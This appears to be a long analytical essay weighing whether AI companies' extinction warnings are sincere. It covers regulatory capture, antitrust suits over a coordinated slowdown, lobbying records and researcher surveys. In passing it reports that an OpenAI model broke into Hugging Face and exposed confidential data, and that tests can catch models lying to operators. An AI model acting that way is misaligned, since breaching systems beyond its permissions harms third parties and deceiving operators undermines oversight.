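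Agenda-setting, which means steering officials towards certain problems, standards or solutions, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, more than any other channel of influence. Lobbying and other direct advocacy came up in 13, influence over academics in 10, and control of information in 9. Influence through the media came up in 7, as did officials' deference to technical experts and famous executives. Developer warnings could work through several of these channels. An executive who testifies about extinction, for example, has status, sets the agenda and knows things about the models that the committee doesn't.

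But most interviewees feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none, the opposite of what Sacks fears. Only three discussed companies using policy to hold back competitors, and two of those doubted that this applied to AI. One said AI developers had no market to protect because their products were not yet commercially successful. The other thought legal barriers mattered little when a training run costs a billion dollars. The first reason is out of date, since Karpf reports that Anthropic has now had two profitable quarters in a row. The second is still somewhat persuasive, for the reasons given in the $20 million example.

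A former congressional staff member described a milder strategy that fits AI well. A large company asks the government to require by law what the company already does, so it pays little extra while its competitors have to catch up. Anthropic's plan for embedded evaluators could work this way, because Anthropic committed to them before asking governments to require them of everyone. So could any law based on existing good practice, since some company has to adopt the practice first. Wei and colleagues address this by counting industry influence as capture only if it produces a policy that harms the public. By that definition, a critic would have to show that a law harms the public as well as that Anthropic would gain from it.

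The same interviewee observed that a company can support people who already hold views that suit it, without having to pay anyone to change their mind. Money could therefore affect the debate even if every warning were sincere. If talk of extinction helps the leading companies, researchers who fear extinction will find funding, posts and invitations a little more easily than equally sincere colleagues who worry about something else.

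The interviews also recorded an earlier use of developers' authority to oppose regulation. In early 2024 one interviewee described executives telling officials that the real builders of AI understood it and were therefore not afraid. Companies on both sides have appealed to technical knowledge when it suited them. Accusations of regulatory capture need the same scrutiny, and Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some made by companies with an interest in avoiding rules.

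### Permission to slow down together

AI companies spend enormous sums to keep up with each other. Suppose two rivals each spend $10 billion on a new model and neither gains customers from the other. If they had agreed to wait a year, each would have kept its $10 billion for that year while its customers went on paying for the older model. That would make a slowdown attractive even to companies that don't fear AI, and a frightening public statement would be a good way to justify it.

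Amodei wrote in September that a coordinated slowdown would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He acknowledged that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult, and asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied the same day that OpenAI did not think it needed an antitrust exemption or a new law to begin.

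Six days later, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The subscribers say the companies agreed to slow down, largely on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly supported it. They argue that an agreement to make progress more slowly than the companies would under competition reduces the value of what subscribers pay for. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country.

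The plaintiffs treat the danger as real. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies controlled its safety. He accepts the executives' account of the danger and concludes that they are the wrong people to manage it.

American courts have dealt with similar claims before. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big carmakers, alleging that they had delayed pollution controls through an agreement to cooperate on them. The carmakers settled that year without admitting the allegation. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price and argued that cheap engineering would be unsafe. The court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. By that reasoning, AI companies could not defend an agreement to slow down just by arguing that racing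 is reckless, so Amodei had a real legal reason to ask for a waiver.

The subscribers still have to prove that there was an agreement. Public praise for a rival's essay does not clearly amount to one, and companies may independently decide to be careful. The Associated Press's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that the plaintiffs don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. Such an objection would be very unlikely to succeed, because the Supreme Court held in a 1961 case, about railroads that had run a publicity campaign against truckers, that antitrust law lets companies campaign for laws that hurt their rivals, whatever their motives. Companies therefore face much more antitrust risk if they agree among themselves to slow down than if they lobby for a compulsory slowdown, although both could be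 equally profitable.

*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and offers another way to organise safety talks. Other writers on antitrust think the law is a real obstacle. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter joint safety tests and information sharing, even when these are clearly beneficial. A contributor to Lawfare makes a similar argument and sees a coordinated pause as the hardest case.

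How much an antitrust waiver would hurt customers depends on what it covers. If companies only told each other about dangerous incidents or tested each other's models, their customers would lose almost nothing. If they agreed on release dates or on how fast their models could improve, they would be agreeing on what a cartel would want to control. The government could avoid this by setting the pace itself after hearing from the companies, their customers and outside experts. A company that only wanted safety should be content with that arrangement, so insisting on private talks about timing would be a reason for more suspicion.

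### Would it be good business?

In late 2024, the journalist Garrison Lovely reported in Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* that among the current leaders of the largest technology companies, only Elon Musk had explicitly called AI an existential risk. If fear of extinction were good for the industry, we would expect most of its leaders to spread it. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving soon. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia compared AI to a microwave oven. According to a book that Lovely cites, Mark Zuckerberg met privately with Musk in 2014 to try to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook might do harm.

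This is strong evidence against a conspiracy by the whole industry, but weaker evidence about Anthropic and OpenAI, whose interests differ from those of the companies Lovely examined. Nvidia sells chips to all the competing developers and would lose from a slowdown. Meta was giving away open-weight models in 2024 and would have lost from a rule against them. A rule that helped the leading developers could hurt both companies, so the capture theory would also predict their silence.

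Lovely also noticed that Altman and Amodei sounded more cheerful as their companies grew. In 2015 Altman joked in public that AI would probably end the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime. By November 2023 he was saying that he didn't think we were all going to go extinct. Lovely attributed the change mainly to pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators, and thought the companies no longer needed fear to raise money, if they ever had. On that account, warnings hurt business, and executives give fewer of them when they have more to lose. But in 2026 the warnings got louder just as the companies had the most to lose. Either the summer's incidents frightened the executives enough to give warnings despite the harm to business, or the harm was smaller than Lovely believed.

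Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, calls the stories about hype, distraction and capture all "clearly false". He points out that many experts with no company to promote share the fear, and that the executives had it before they ran AI companies. In 2013, when Amodei did not work in technology, he took part in a long debate about the risk from superintelligence. In 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he told a podcast that he hoped AI organisations could learn to cooperate on safety instead of racing. Page Hedley, whom Amodei hired as an adviser that year, proposed a coalition of AI companies that would work with an international body. Hedley recalls that Greg Brockman could not see how this would help OpenAI beat its competitors, and kept asking how it could raise more money.

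The episode counts against the theory that Amodei invented a safety excuse for a cartel in 2026, because he wanted coordination nine years earlier, when he had no company of his own to protect. It also suggests at least one senior colleague saw no profit in the idea. The 2026 proposals may still be self-interested, since a person can hold a belief for years and find it easier to act on once it becomes profitable.

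Alexander's last argument is that such plots would be "incredibly dumb". Events since September give this some support. The warnings have led to a lawsuit against the companies and a bill to ban their most ambitious products. President Trump, whose administration would have to grant any favours, has called talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX", so this was an unpromising time for a company to seek protection from the state.

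Even so, a gamble of this kind could make sense. Suppose, with invented numbers, that favourable rules would add $5 billion to the value of a company worth $500 billion, and that a ban would destroy all of it. The warning pays only if it raises the chance of favourable rules by more than 100 times as much as it raises the chance of a ban. If it raises the chance of favourable rules by 20 percentage points and the chance of a ban by 1, the company loses $4 billion on average. If Congress is so unlikely to pass a ban that the warning raises that chance by only 0.1 points, the company gains $500 million on average. An executive who thought the Sanders bill had no chance of passing could therefore rationally warn of extinction for profit.

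## Whether the companies' conduct matches their words

What a company has built, delayed, promised and lobbied for is easier to check than its executives' motives. People who believe that AI may kill everyone should sometimes do things that would make no sense if they were only saying so. AI developers have done some things like this, but also many that someone who didn't believe the warnings would have done just as readily.

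### Fears that came before the companies

Amodei and Elon Musk both feared AI before their AI companies existed. Amodei was debating the risk from superintelligence by 2013. He recalls in his November essay that he came to AI from biology in 2014, hoping it would speed up medical research. In 2016, five years before Anthropic existed, he co-wrote a paper on how AI systems could cause accidents. Musk told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in October 2014 that with AI "we are summoning the demon". He had been an early investor in DeepMind, but Google had bought it that January, so he no longer had a stake in it to promote.

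Altman's case is less clear. He published his essay about the greatest threat to humanity in February 2015, about ten months before he and Musk announced OpenAI. By May he was already planning something like it. In an email later disclosed in a lawsuit between them, he told Musk that stopping people from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". A frightening essay could have helped him attract donors and recruits, although OpenAI began as a nonprofit with no shares to sell.

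Altman was more guarded in front of people who could regulate him. At the Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal read him the sentence from 2015, suggested that he might have had jobs in mind, and asked for his biggest nightmare. Altman answered by talking about jobs. Gary Marcus, an AI critic testifying beside him, told the senators that he didn't think employment was Altman's worst fear and that Altman hadn't said what was. Altman spoke of significant harm to the world only after that, and he didn't mention extinction. Two weeks later he signed the statement warning of extinction.

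At the hearing, Blumenthal quoted Altman's own most alarming sentence to him, and Altman declined to repeat it, which would be odd if he wanted to frighten Congress into protecting OpenAI. But Altman also asked for an agency to license the most capable models, and a moderate tone may suit such a request better than talk of doom. At the least, he adjusts his wording to his audience, which is a good reason to give more weight to his actions.

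### Money left behind

In 2024 OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a promise never to criticise the company, and threatened to cancel the shares they had already earned if they refused. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance and forecasting researcher, refused that spring. Alexander says the shares at risk were worth $2 million, and Kokotajlo has described them as most of his family's wealth. After the news site Vox exposed the terms in May, OpenAI withdrew them, so he kept his shares. His refusal is still good evidence, because he expected to lose the money.

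A cynic would have signed, since signing required only silence. Kokotajlo, who now thinks there is about an 80% chance that AI kills everyone, had more reason than a cynic to want the freedom to speak, and perhaps less use for the money, since he doubted he would live to retire. Risking $2 million to become famous as a critic would have been a strange gamble, though he might have hoped for that.

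The exit papers also count slightly against the theory that fear is good advertising. OpenAI was using valuable shares to discourage former staff from criticising it, which would have included warning publicly that its work was reckless. The terms covered all criticism, though, so they don't show that OpenAI objected to such warnings in particular.

Alexander counts dozens of others who left AI companies and then warned about the technology, including Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021 to found an alignment nonprofit, and Coxon, who gave up unvested shares in Anthropic. These people are probably the most frightened employees and the ones who could best afford to leave. Their sacrifices are strong evidence that they mean what they say, but not evidence of what the executives at those companies believe.

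### Six weeks and fourteen days

Anthropic's delay of its next model is the best recent example of a sacrifice by a company. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) reproduces the relevant passage of Amodei's essay in full. Anthropic put off pretraining, the initial stage of training, from November to January, mainly to protect the model's weights (its trained parameters) from theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

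A commenter named Archimedes asked whether the delay was safety-washing. Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and planned to use its chips for later stages of training anyway, in which case the delay would barely set the company back. Another commenter replied that Amodei had spoken so publicly that an employee would expose a sham. That is some protection, but if Anthropic truthfully described a delay that happened to suit its schedule, an employee would have no lie to expose. Embedded evaluators could settle the matter by publishing how Anthropic used its chips in those weeks.

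The announcement also gave the first chance to see how investors in an AI developer react to such news. Anthropic had listed its shares on 19 November and raised $81 billion, the largest listing on record. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay. This is weak evidence that investors reward caution, because the shares had been trading for little more than a week, too short a time to establish how much they normally moved in a day. VandeHei and Allen report that Anthropic also disclosed that day that its unreleased models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards, which investors may have read as a sign of strength. Still, the rise suggests that shareholders didn't regard the delay as a serious loss. If executives foresaw that reaction, they would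 have expected their signal to cost the company little, at least in the stock market.

ABC News also reports an estimate by METR, a nonprofit evaluator that Anthropic had invited in, that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, Anthropic could stop all work for six weeks of a year and still make as much progress in the other 46 as it would have made in 92 weeks at the old pace. Only pretraining has actually stopped. Anthropic may well lose ground to its rivals because of the delay, but the interruption is small compared with how much the company has sped up.

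Anthropic has also adopted a policy of waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei wants a law to require perhaps 60 to 90 days. Anthropic is therefore willing to wait, on its own, roughly a sixth to a quarter as long as it would accept if every company had to.

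Altman said that an accident, the Hugging Face break-in, had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, as Axios reported in the summer. Afterwards OpenAI also put off its stock-market listing beyond 2026 while it worked on safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), whereas Anthropic went ahead with its own. But on 3 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and promoted it as a "generational leap". Three days later its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer" (Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* sets the two events side by side). Because he wrote "for much longer", his statement does not directly contradict the release, but a company can make the same statement before every release.

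### Promises dropped and kept

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team that would work on controlling superintelligence. Within a year both of the team's leaders had resigned and the company had dissolved the team. Fortune reported that the team never received the promised share. Jan Leike, one of the leaders, wrote as he left that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

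Anthropic's dropped promise was more important because it was a promise to pause, which is what critics now demand. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 committed it to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it gave up the commitment to pause unilaterally. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that stopping alone would not help anyone while competitors pressed ahead. He may be right, but Anthropic also had competitors when it made the promise. A promise to pause matters most when keeping it would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew this one without ever having paused under it. Within four months, in June, it became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism.

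On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". Amodei had signed the nonprofit's 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* reports the central charge, that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February decision. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

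The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they can't all have had the same complaint. Many believe the danger is real and that Anthropic's conduct doesn't match its seriousness. Their criticism doesn't suggest that the warnings are false. A doctor who smokes may still be right about smoking, and patients would be foolish to start because the doctor does.

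Anthropic has kept its September promise to admit embedded evaluators, and METR's report on its speed shows that these evaluators can publish awkward findings. OpenAI said it would do the same, and in November it announced agreements with four outside groups. These promises are a smaller sacrifice than a pause, but they would be harder to keep for a company with something to hide.

### The record on actual laws

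Supporting regulation is easy when no specific law is being considered. The two companies that warn most loudly about their technology have behaved quite differently when one was.

| When | Rule | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | EU AI Act | Lobbied to keep general-purpose models out of the high-risk class | Little public role |
| 2024 | California's SB 1047 | Opposed | Sought weaker terms, then leaned in favour |
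| 2025 | California's SB 53 | Opposed | Supported |
| 2025 | Federal override of state AI laws | Asked for it | Fought a ban on state laws |
| Summer 2026 | Massachusetts risk reviews | Resisted | Supported |
| Later in 2026 | Binding federal rules | Asked for them in September | Outlined its own bill in November |

In a 2022 paper sent to European officials, OpenAI argued that GPT-3, its main model at the time, was not in itself a high-risk system. Time obtained the paper and published its contents in June 2023. By then Altman had asked the US Senate for a licensing agency. Eight days after that request, he told reporters in London that OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the planned law, but he took this back within days.

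California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to test them for catastrophic risks and keep the ability to shut them down, and it would have let the state's attorney general sue the developers. OpenAI opposed the bill in August 2024, arguing that such rules should be left to the federal government and that the bill would drive engineers out of the state. Kokotajlo and another former employee, William Saunders, replied that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation, but "now, when actual regulation is on the table, he opposes it". Google and Meta also opposed the bill, while Musk supported it. Anthropic first asked legislators to weaken the bill's enforcement, got much of what it wanted, and then told Governor Newsom that the benefits probably outweighed the costs, but he vetoed it.

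OpenAI's preference for federal rules would have been a good reason to oppose a state bill if it had then supported a federal one. In March 2025 it asked the White House to shield developers from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation. In May, when Senator Ted Cruz asked about a European-style system of prior approval, Altman said it would be "disastrous", although he had proposed licences to the Senate two years earlier. This is the clearest case of a company asking for regulation and then opposing specific forms of it. Altman gave the race with China as the reason, but that race had already begun when he first asked for regulation.

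Amodei campaigned in 2025 against a proposed ten-year federal ban on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1. In his November essay, he says that any federal law should mainly set minimum standards that states can exceed, and that obeying safety rules should not protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes both passages with approval in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. A company seeking protection through regulation would normally want one national rulebook and immunity for following it, so Anthropic's position here goes against what the capture theory predicts.

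Political donations show the same division. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state laws on AI, started in August 2025 with commitments of more than $100 million. Greg Brockman was one of its main donors, though he gave as a private individual. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safety rules. Brad Carson, the advocate of incident reporting and audits, helps to lead it. The gift is consistent with Anthropic's words, but it also means that some of the people who cite developer warnings in Washington have financial backing from a developer.

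After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI began asking for laws it had once resisted. The incident had triggered none of SB 53's disclosure rules. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), the company asked the state in August to extend the law to models still in training. It wanted the new reporting duty to cover a narrow set of incidents, in which a model gets past a third party's security and exposes confidential information. The Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI had already reported, fits that description almost exactly.

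OpenAI went much further in September, when it asked Congress to mandate testing, independent assessment, incident reporting and pre-release evaluations, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety requirements* (2026) adds that OpenAI backed four California bills and would keep supporting state laws until Congress acted. On 15 September it endorsed parts of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress. This was the first time it had backed a federal requirement for outside audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

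But in the same weeks OpenAI was resisting outside reviews in Massachusetts. The state senate had passed a plan to have independent experts assess each leading developer's models for catastrophic risk at least every 120 days and to publish the results. *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) reports that Anthropic called the plan the strongest AI legislation in the country. OpenAI preferred the Illinois law, under which an auditor checks once a year that a company is following its own safety guidelines. OpenAI's head of state policy compared that to an annual car inspection, and the Massachusetts reviews to taking the engine apart. Google also disagreed with Anthropic over the plan, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

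OpenAI argued that frequent reviews would slow the release of models that defend against cyberattacks. That could be true, but the plan was about as mild as an independent check on danger can be, because the state could not have used the findings to stop development. If OpenAI's leaders believe what they told Congress three weeks later, it is hard to see why the company objected to an outside review every four months.

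Alex Bores, a New York legislator, cited Massachusetts when he accused technology companies of "messaging one thing" and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. Bores wrote New York's AI safety law, and Leading the Future has campaigned against him, so he isn't a neutral observer. On the record up to the summer of 2026, he was largely right about OpenAI and largely wrong about Anthropic. OpenAI's September positions could mean that the break-in frightened its leaders, or that they expected laws to pass and wanted to influence them. Its lobbying when a federal bill reaches a vote will be better evidence than its earlier record or its September positions.

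### "Agree not to build it"

On 13 September, the day after Amodei's first essay on pacing, David Sacks asked why the companies needed the government at all. He said they were the frontier, so the easiest way to avoid superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". According to Constantin's *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026), he told them to go ahead, but to stop asking for a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" and for an approval process that would replace product liability. Bolt's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), published by Townhall, treated the companies' request for help as a bluff.

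No law requires AI companies to train larger models, and Sacks is right that each could stop tomorrow. His challenge is particularly awkward for Amodei. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he gives no test that outsiders or Anthropic's own staff could use to tell when that point had come.

But companies that "agree" to slow down, as Sacks advised, risk an antitrust suit. Five days after he gave that advice, the subscribers' lawsuit accused four companies of making such an agreement. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint cites Amodei's remark about a waiver and Altman's reply. The Trump administration also sent mixed signals. In the week before Sacks told the companies to slow down if they wished, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that the United States couldn't pause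 "because the Chinese won't pause".

### The race reply

The companies answer Sacks by pointing to each other, describing what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies each choose whether to slow down or race, and higher numbers mean a better outcome for that company.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

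If B slows, A gets 4 by racing and only 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and nothing by slowing. So A does better by racing whatever B does, and B is in the same position. They both race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if they both slowed.

With these payoffs, a company can sincerely want a slowdown, keep racing, and ask the government to make everyone stop without contradicting itself. A penalty of 2 points for racing would make slowing the better choice whatever the rival did. Racing would then be worth 2 instead of 4 against a rival that slowed, and minus 1 against one that raced. The companies might slow down even without a law if they faced the same choice repeatedly and could see what the other had done. A company that broke a mutual slowdown would gain 1 point at once and lose 2 in every later round. That would deter it as long as it valued each round at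 least a third as much as the one before, and as long as a single round's lead could not win the race permanently. Many people in the industry fear that self-improving AI would give a company such a lead.

Competition explains why a company that fears its own technology might keep building it, but a company without that fear would also race and could defend itself in the same words. Suppose that 80% of sincere companies in this position would keep building, as would all insincere ones. Someone who initially thought a company was 50% likely to be sincere should then lower that estimate only to about 44% on learning that it was still building. There is also a selection effect, because a company that had stopped out of fear would no longer be at the frontier, and few people would quote its warnings.

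A better test is to examine the 4 in the table, which assumes that winning the race alone is the best outcome. That assumption suits an ordinary product but is odd for one that might kill its makers. If A thinks that racing is dangerous even when B holds back, its 4 might fall to 2. A would then prefer to slow down whenever B did, and would race only for fear that B was racing. Two companies with these preferences would need proof of what the other was doing rather than penalties, and they should be eager to give and receive that proof.

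Roger Dearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, puts rough numbers on Anthropic's view. Perhaps there is about an 80% chance that things go well if Anthropic moves quickly, but only a 60% chance if one of its competitors does. Anthropic would then lower humanity's chances by 20 percentage points if it stopped alone. The arithmetic is correct, and it can justify staying in the race for anyone who trusts their own company more than the others. But OpenAI's staff may well reason the same way about OpenAI, and at most one of the two companies can be right that it is the safer one.

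The race reply also assumes that the rivals' speed is fixed. Altman wanted OpenAI so that somebody other than Google would develop advanced AI first. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic to build AI more carefully. Musk signed an open letter in March 2023 asking for a six-month pause in training the largest models, and registered his own AI company, xAI, that same month. All three feared what others would build, and each added a competitor to the race. Mowshowitz makes this objection to Anthropic's "Race to the Top", the theory that its good practices spread to its rivals. He argues that by also racing towards superintelligence, Anthropic leads its rivals to copy its speed as well as its safety practices.

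Competition also does not explain why the companies slow down so little when they have room to. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases, and he wrote in September that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up relatively little. If so, the American companies could together slow down by a few months and still be ahead. His six weeks use some of this room. The payoff table can explain why the rest goes unused only if the companies expect each other to take advantage of a slowdown. Shared inspectors could reduce that problem before Congress passed anything.

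### Executives, staff and leavers

These arguments apply best to executives, because they decide how fast a company moves. An engineer who resigns doesn't hand the lead to a rival, because the employer will usually find a replacement. The race is therefore a weak reason for staff to stay, though leaving would also achieve little. A researcher who fears extinction and stays to work on alignment is acting sensibly. Someone who shares that fear but works on making the models more capable is harder to explain, unless they stay for the salary or doubt that the fear is justified.

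Staff also risk more by speaking in some cases than in others. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording of the July letter on pacing, and two of the employers endorsed it. Signing it can't have taken much courage at those companies, even though the letter looks like a revolt. In September 2024, by contrast, more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies publicly urged Newsom to sign SB 1047, which OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed. That letter had a tenth as many signatures, but it is better evidence of what its signatories believed.

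Former employees can speak most freely, though some now run or work for organisations that depend on public concern about AI. Current employees may be more worried than their public statements suggest. VandeHei and Allen cite reporting by their colleague Madison Mills that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some want to stop training new ones entirely. Dearnaley takes Amodei's essay to mean that Anthropic has moved a significant number of researchers from improving its models' abilities to alignment and safety. Investors might not notice such a transfer, but it takes skilled people away from the next product, and a company only pretending to be afraid would have little reason to make it.

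## Whether building AI makes people good judges of its dangers

The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared a Turing Award. Hinton and Bengio fear that AI could destroy humanity, while LeCun, as Alexander notes, says he isn't worried. All three are probably sincere, and nobody doubts that they understand neural networks, so sincerity and technical knowledge are not enough to settle how dangerous AI is.

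### Four things a legislator needs to know

Legislators need to know what frontier models can do now, what they will soon be able to do, how much harm that could cause, and which rules would reduce the harm. Step 1 of the argument treats all of this as a single kind of knowledge, but access to unreleased models helps a lot with judging present abilities and much less with the rest.

OpenAI's staff could study how their models had broken into Hugging Face, while most outsiders knew only what the company disclosed. Developers lose this kind of advantage when they release a model or let outside evaluators work inside the company, so outsiders should not have to take their word for long about what a model can do.

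Developers also see the results of new training runs months before the public does, which should help them predict the next year of progress but doesn't make them good at it. Stephanie Chan, who signed *Pacing the Frontier* after a decade in AI, commented that the speed of progress keeps surprising her "no matter how often I update my predictions". Prediction will be harder still if AI starts to design its own successors, because a developer who has used today's best unreleased model hasn't seen what that model might eventually build. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) argues that we don't even have clear frameworks for thinking about likely outcomes.

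How much harm AI does will depend largely on things outside AI companies. Tests can show that a model lies to its operators, but not how many people it would hurt, which also depends on how well power companies protect their computers and how quickly governments react. Some people who know about these outside factors are also worried. In the survey behind the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), most national security experts put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above what they would tolerate in pursuit of global AI leadership. The respondents included retired admirals and generals, who don't sell AI models. But the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, supported the survey.

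Developers can explain which rules are technically workable, as Sam McCandlish did when he disclosed how little computing most of Anthropic's models had needed. But training models teaches them little about how regulators behave, so even if they are right about the danger, they could easily be wrong about whether an agency can contain it. When the Council on Foreign Relations asked 350 foreign policy experts about the world of 2035, more than 80% expected the governance of AI to be fragmented, and only 5% expected domestic institutions such as regulators and courts to keep up with the technology.

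### What researchers say when asked

Surveys can show whether the fear extends beyond the people who make the news. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has led the best-known series. In October 2023 her team wrote to everyone they could reach who had published the year before in six leading AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 2,778 people answered, 15% of those contacted. The median respondent saw a 5% chance that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave very high figures.

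In 2024, 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, answered the next survey in the series. Alexander reports that over half put the chance of such an outcome at 10% or more, and that 72% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. In 2023, between 41% and 51% gave a figure of 10% or more, depending on the wording of the question, so opinion may have changed only slightly.

Opinion among AI researchers has probably moved further since. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, about 35% of respondents said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38% said faster progress would. The surveys aren't strictly comparable, and a wish for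 slower progress isn't an estimate of danger, since someone who thinks extinction very unlikely may still want schools and employers to have more time to adjust.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, examined why experts' opinions differ. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published machine-learning papers, and 111 (10%) answered. Their beliefs formed two clusters. Some saw AI as a tool that people could always switch off, while others expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control. Of all respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements, which suggests that "concerned" covers a wide range of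 views.

The least worried respondents knew the least about the theory of AI risk. Across the whole sample, 63% had at most heard of the term "instrumental convergence", the prediction that AI systems with very different goals would all seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. Field infers that ignorance of safety research feeds scepticism, but scepticism could also explain the ignorance, since people who find an idea far-fetched seldom read much about it. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from an AI safety fellowship, so they probably took the danger seriously before they knew all the terms. The most worried respondents were also slightly less familiar with machine learning itself, which doesn't fit well with the idea that people come to fear AI by building it.

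### How the wording changes the answer

In 2023 Grace and colleagues assigned each researcher at random to one of three questions about extinction.

| What the researcher had to estimate | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that future AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| The same, through human inability to control advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |

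Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could lead to extinction, so it can't be a more likely cause than all the ways combined. Yet the researchers asked about loss of control gave higher figures than those asked the general question. Naming a mechanism probably made the disaster easier to imagine. If a few extra words can double the median, the 5% figure is only a rough sign of concern.

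The forecasts of progress have the same weakness. The researchers' combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When Grace and colleagues asked instead about automating every occupation, the date for a 50% chance was 2116. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so a gap of 69 years is hard to justify.

Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment by Ezra Karger and others, in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. Their estimates were nearly a million times lower when the question included examples of unlikely events, such as dying from a lightning strike. Some critics conclude that survey respondents who answer 5% may really believe the chance is a tiny fraction of 1%. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Grace replies that people who believed in a 0.0001% chance and wanted a whole number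 would write 0 or 1, not 5. This answers the charge of careless rounding well, but it doesn't show which way of asking the question produces more accurate estimates.

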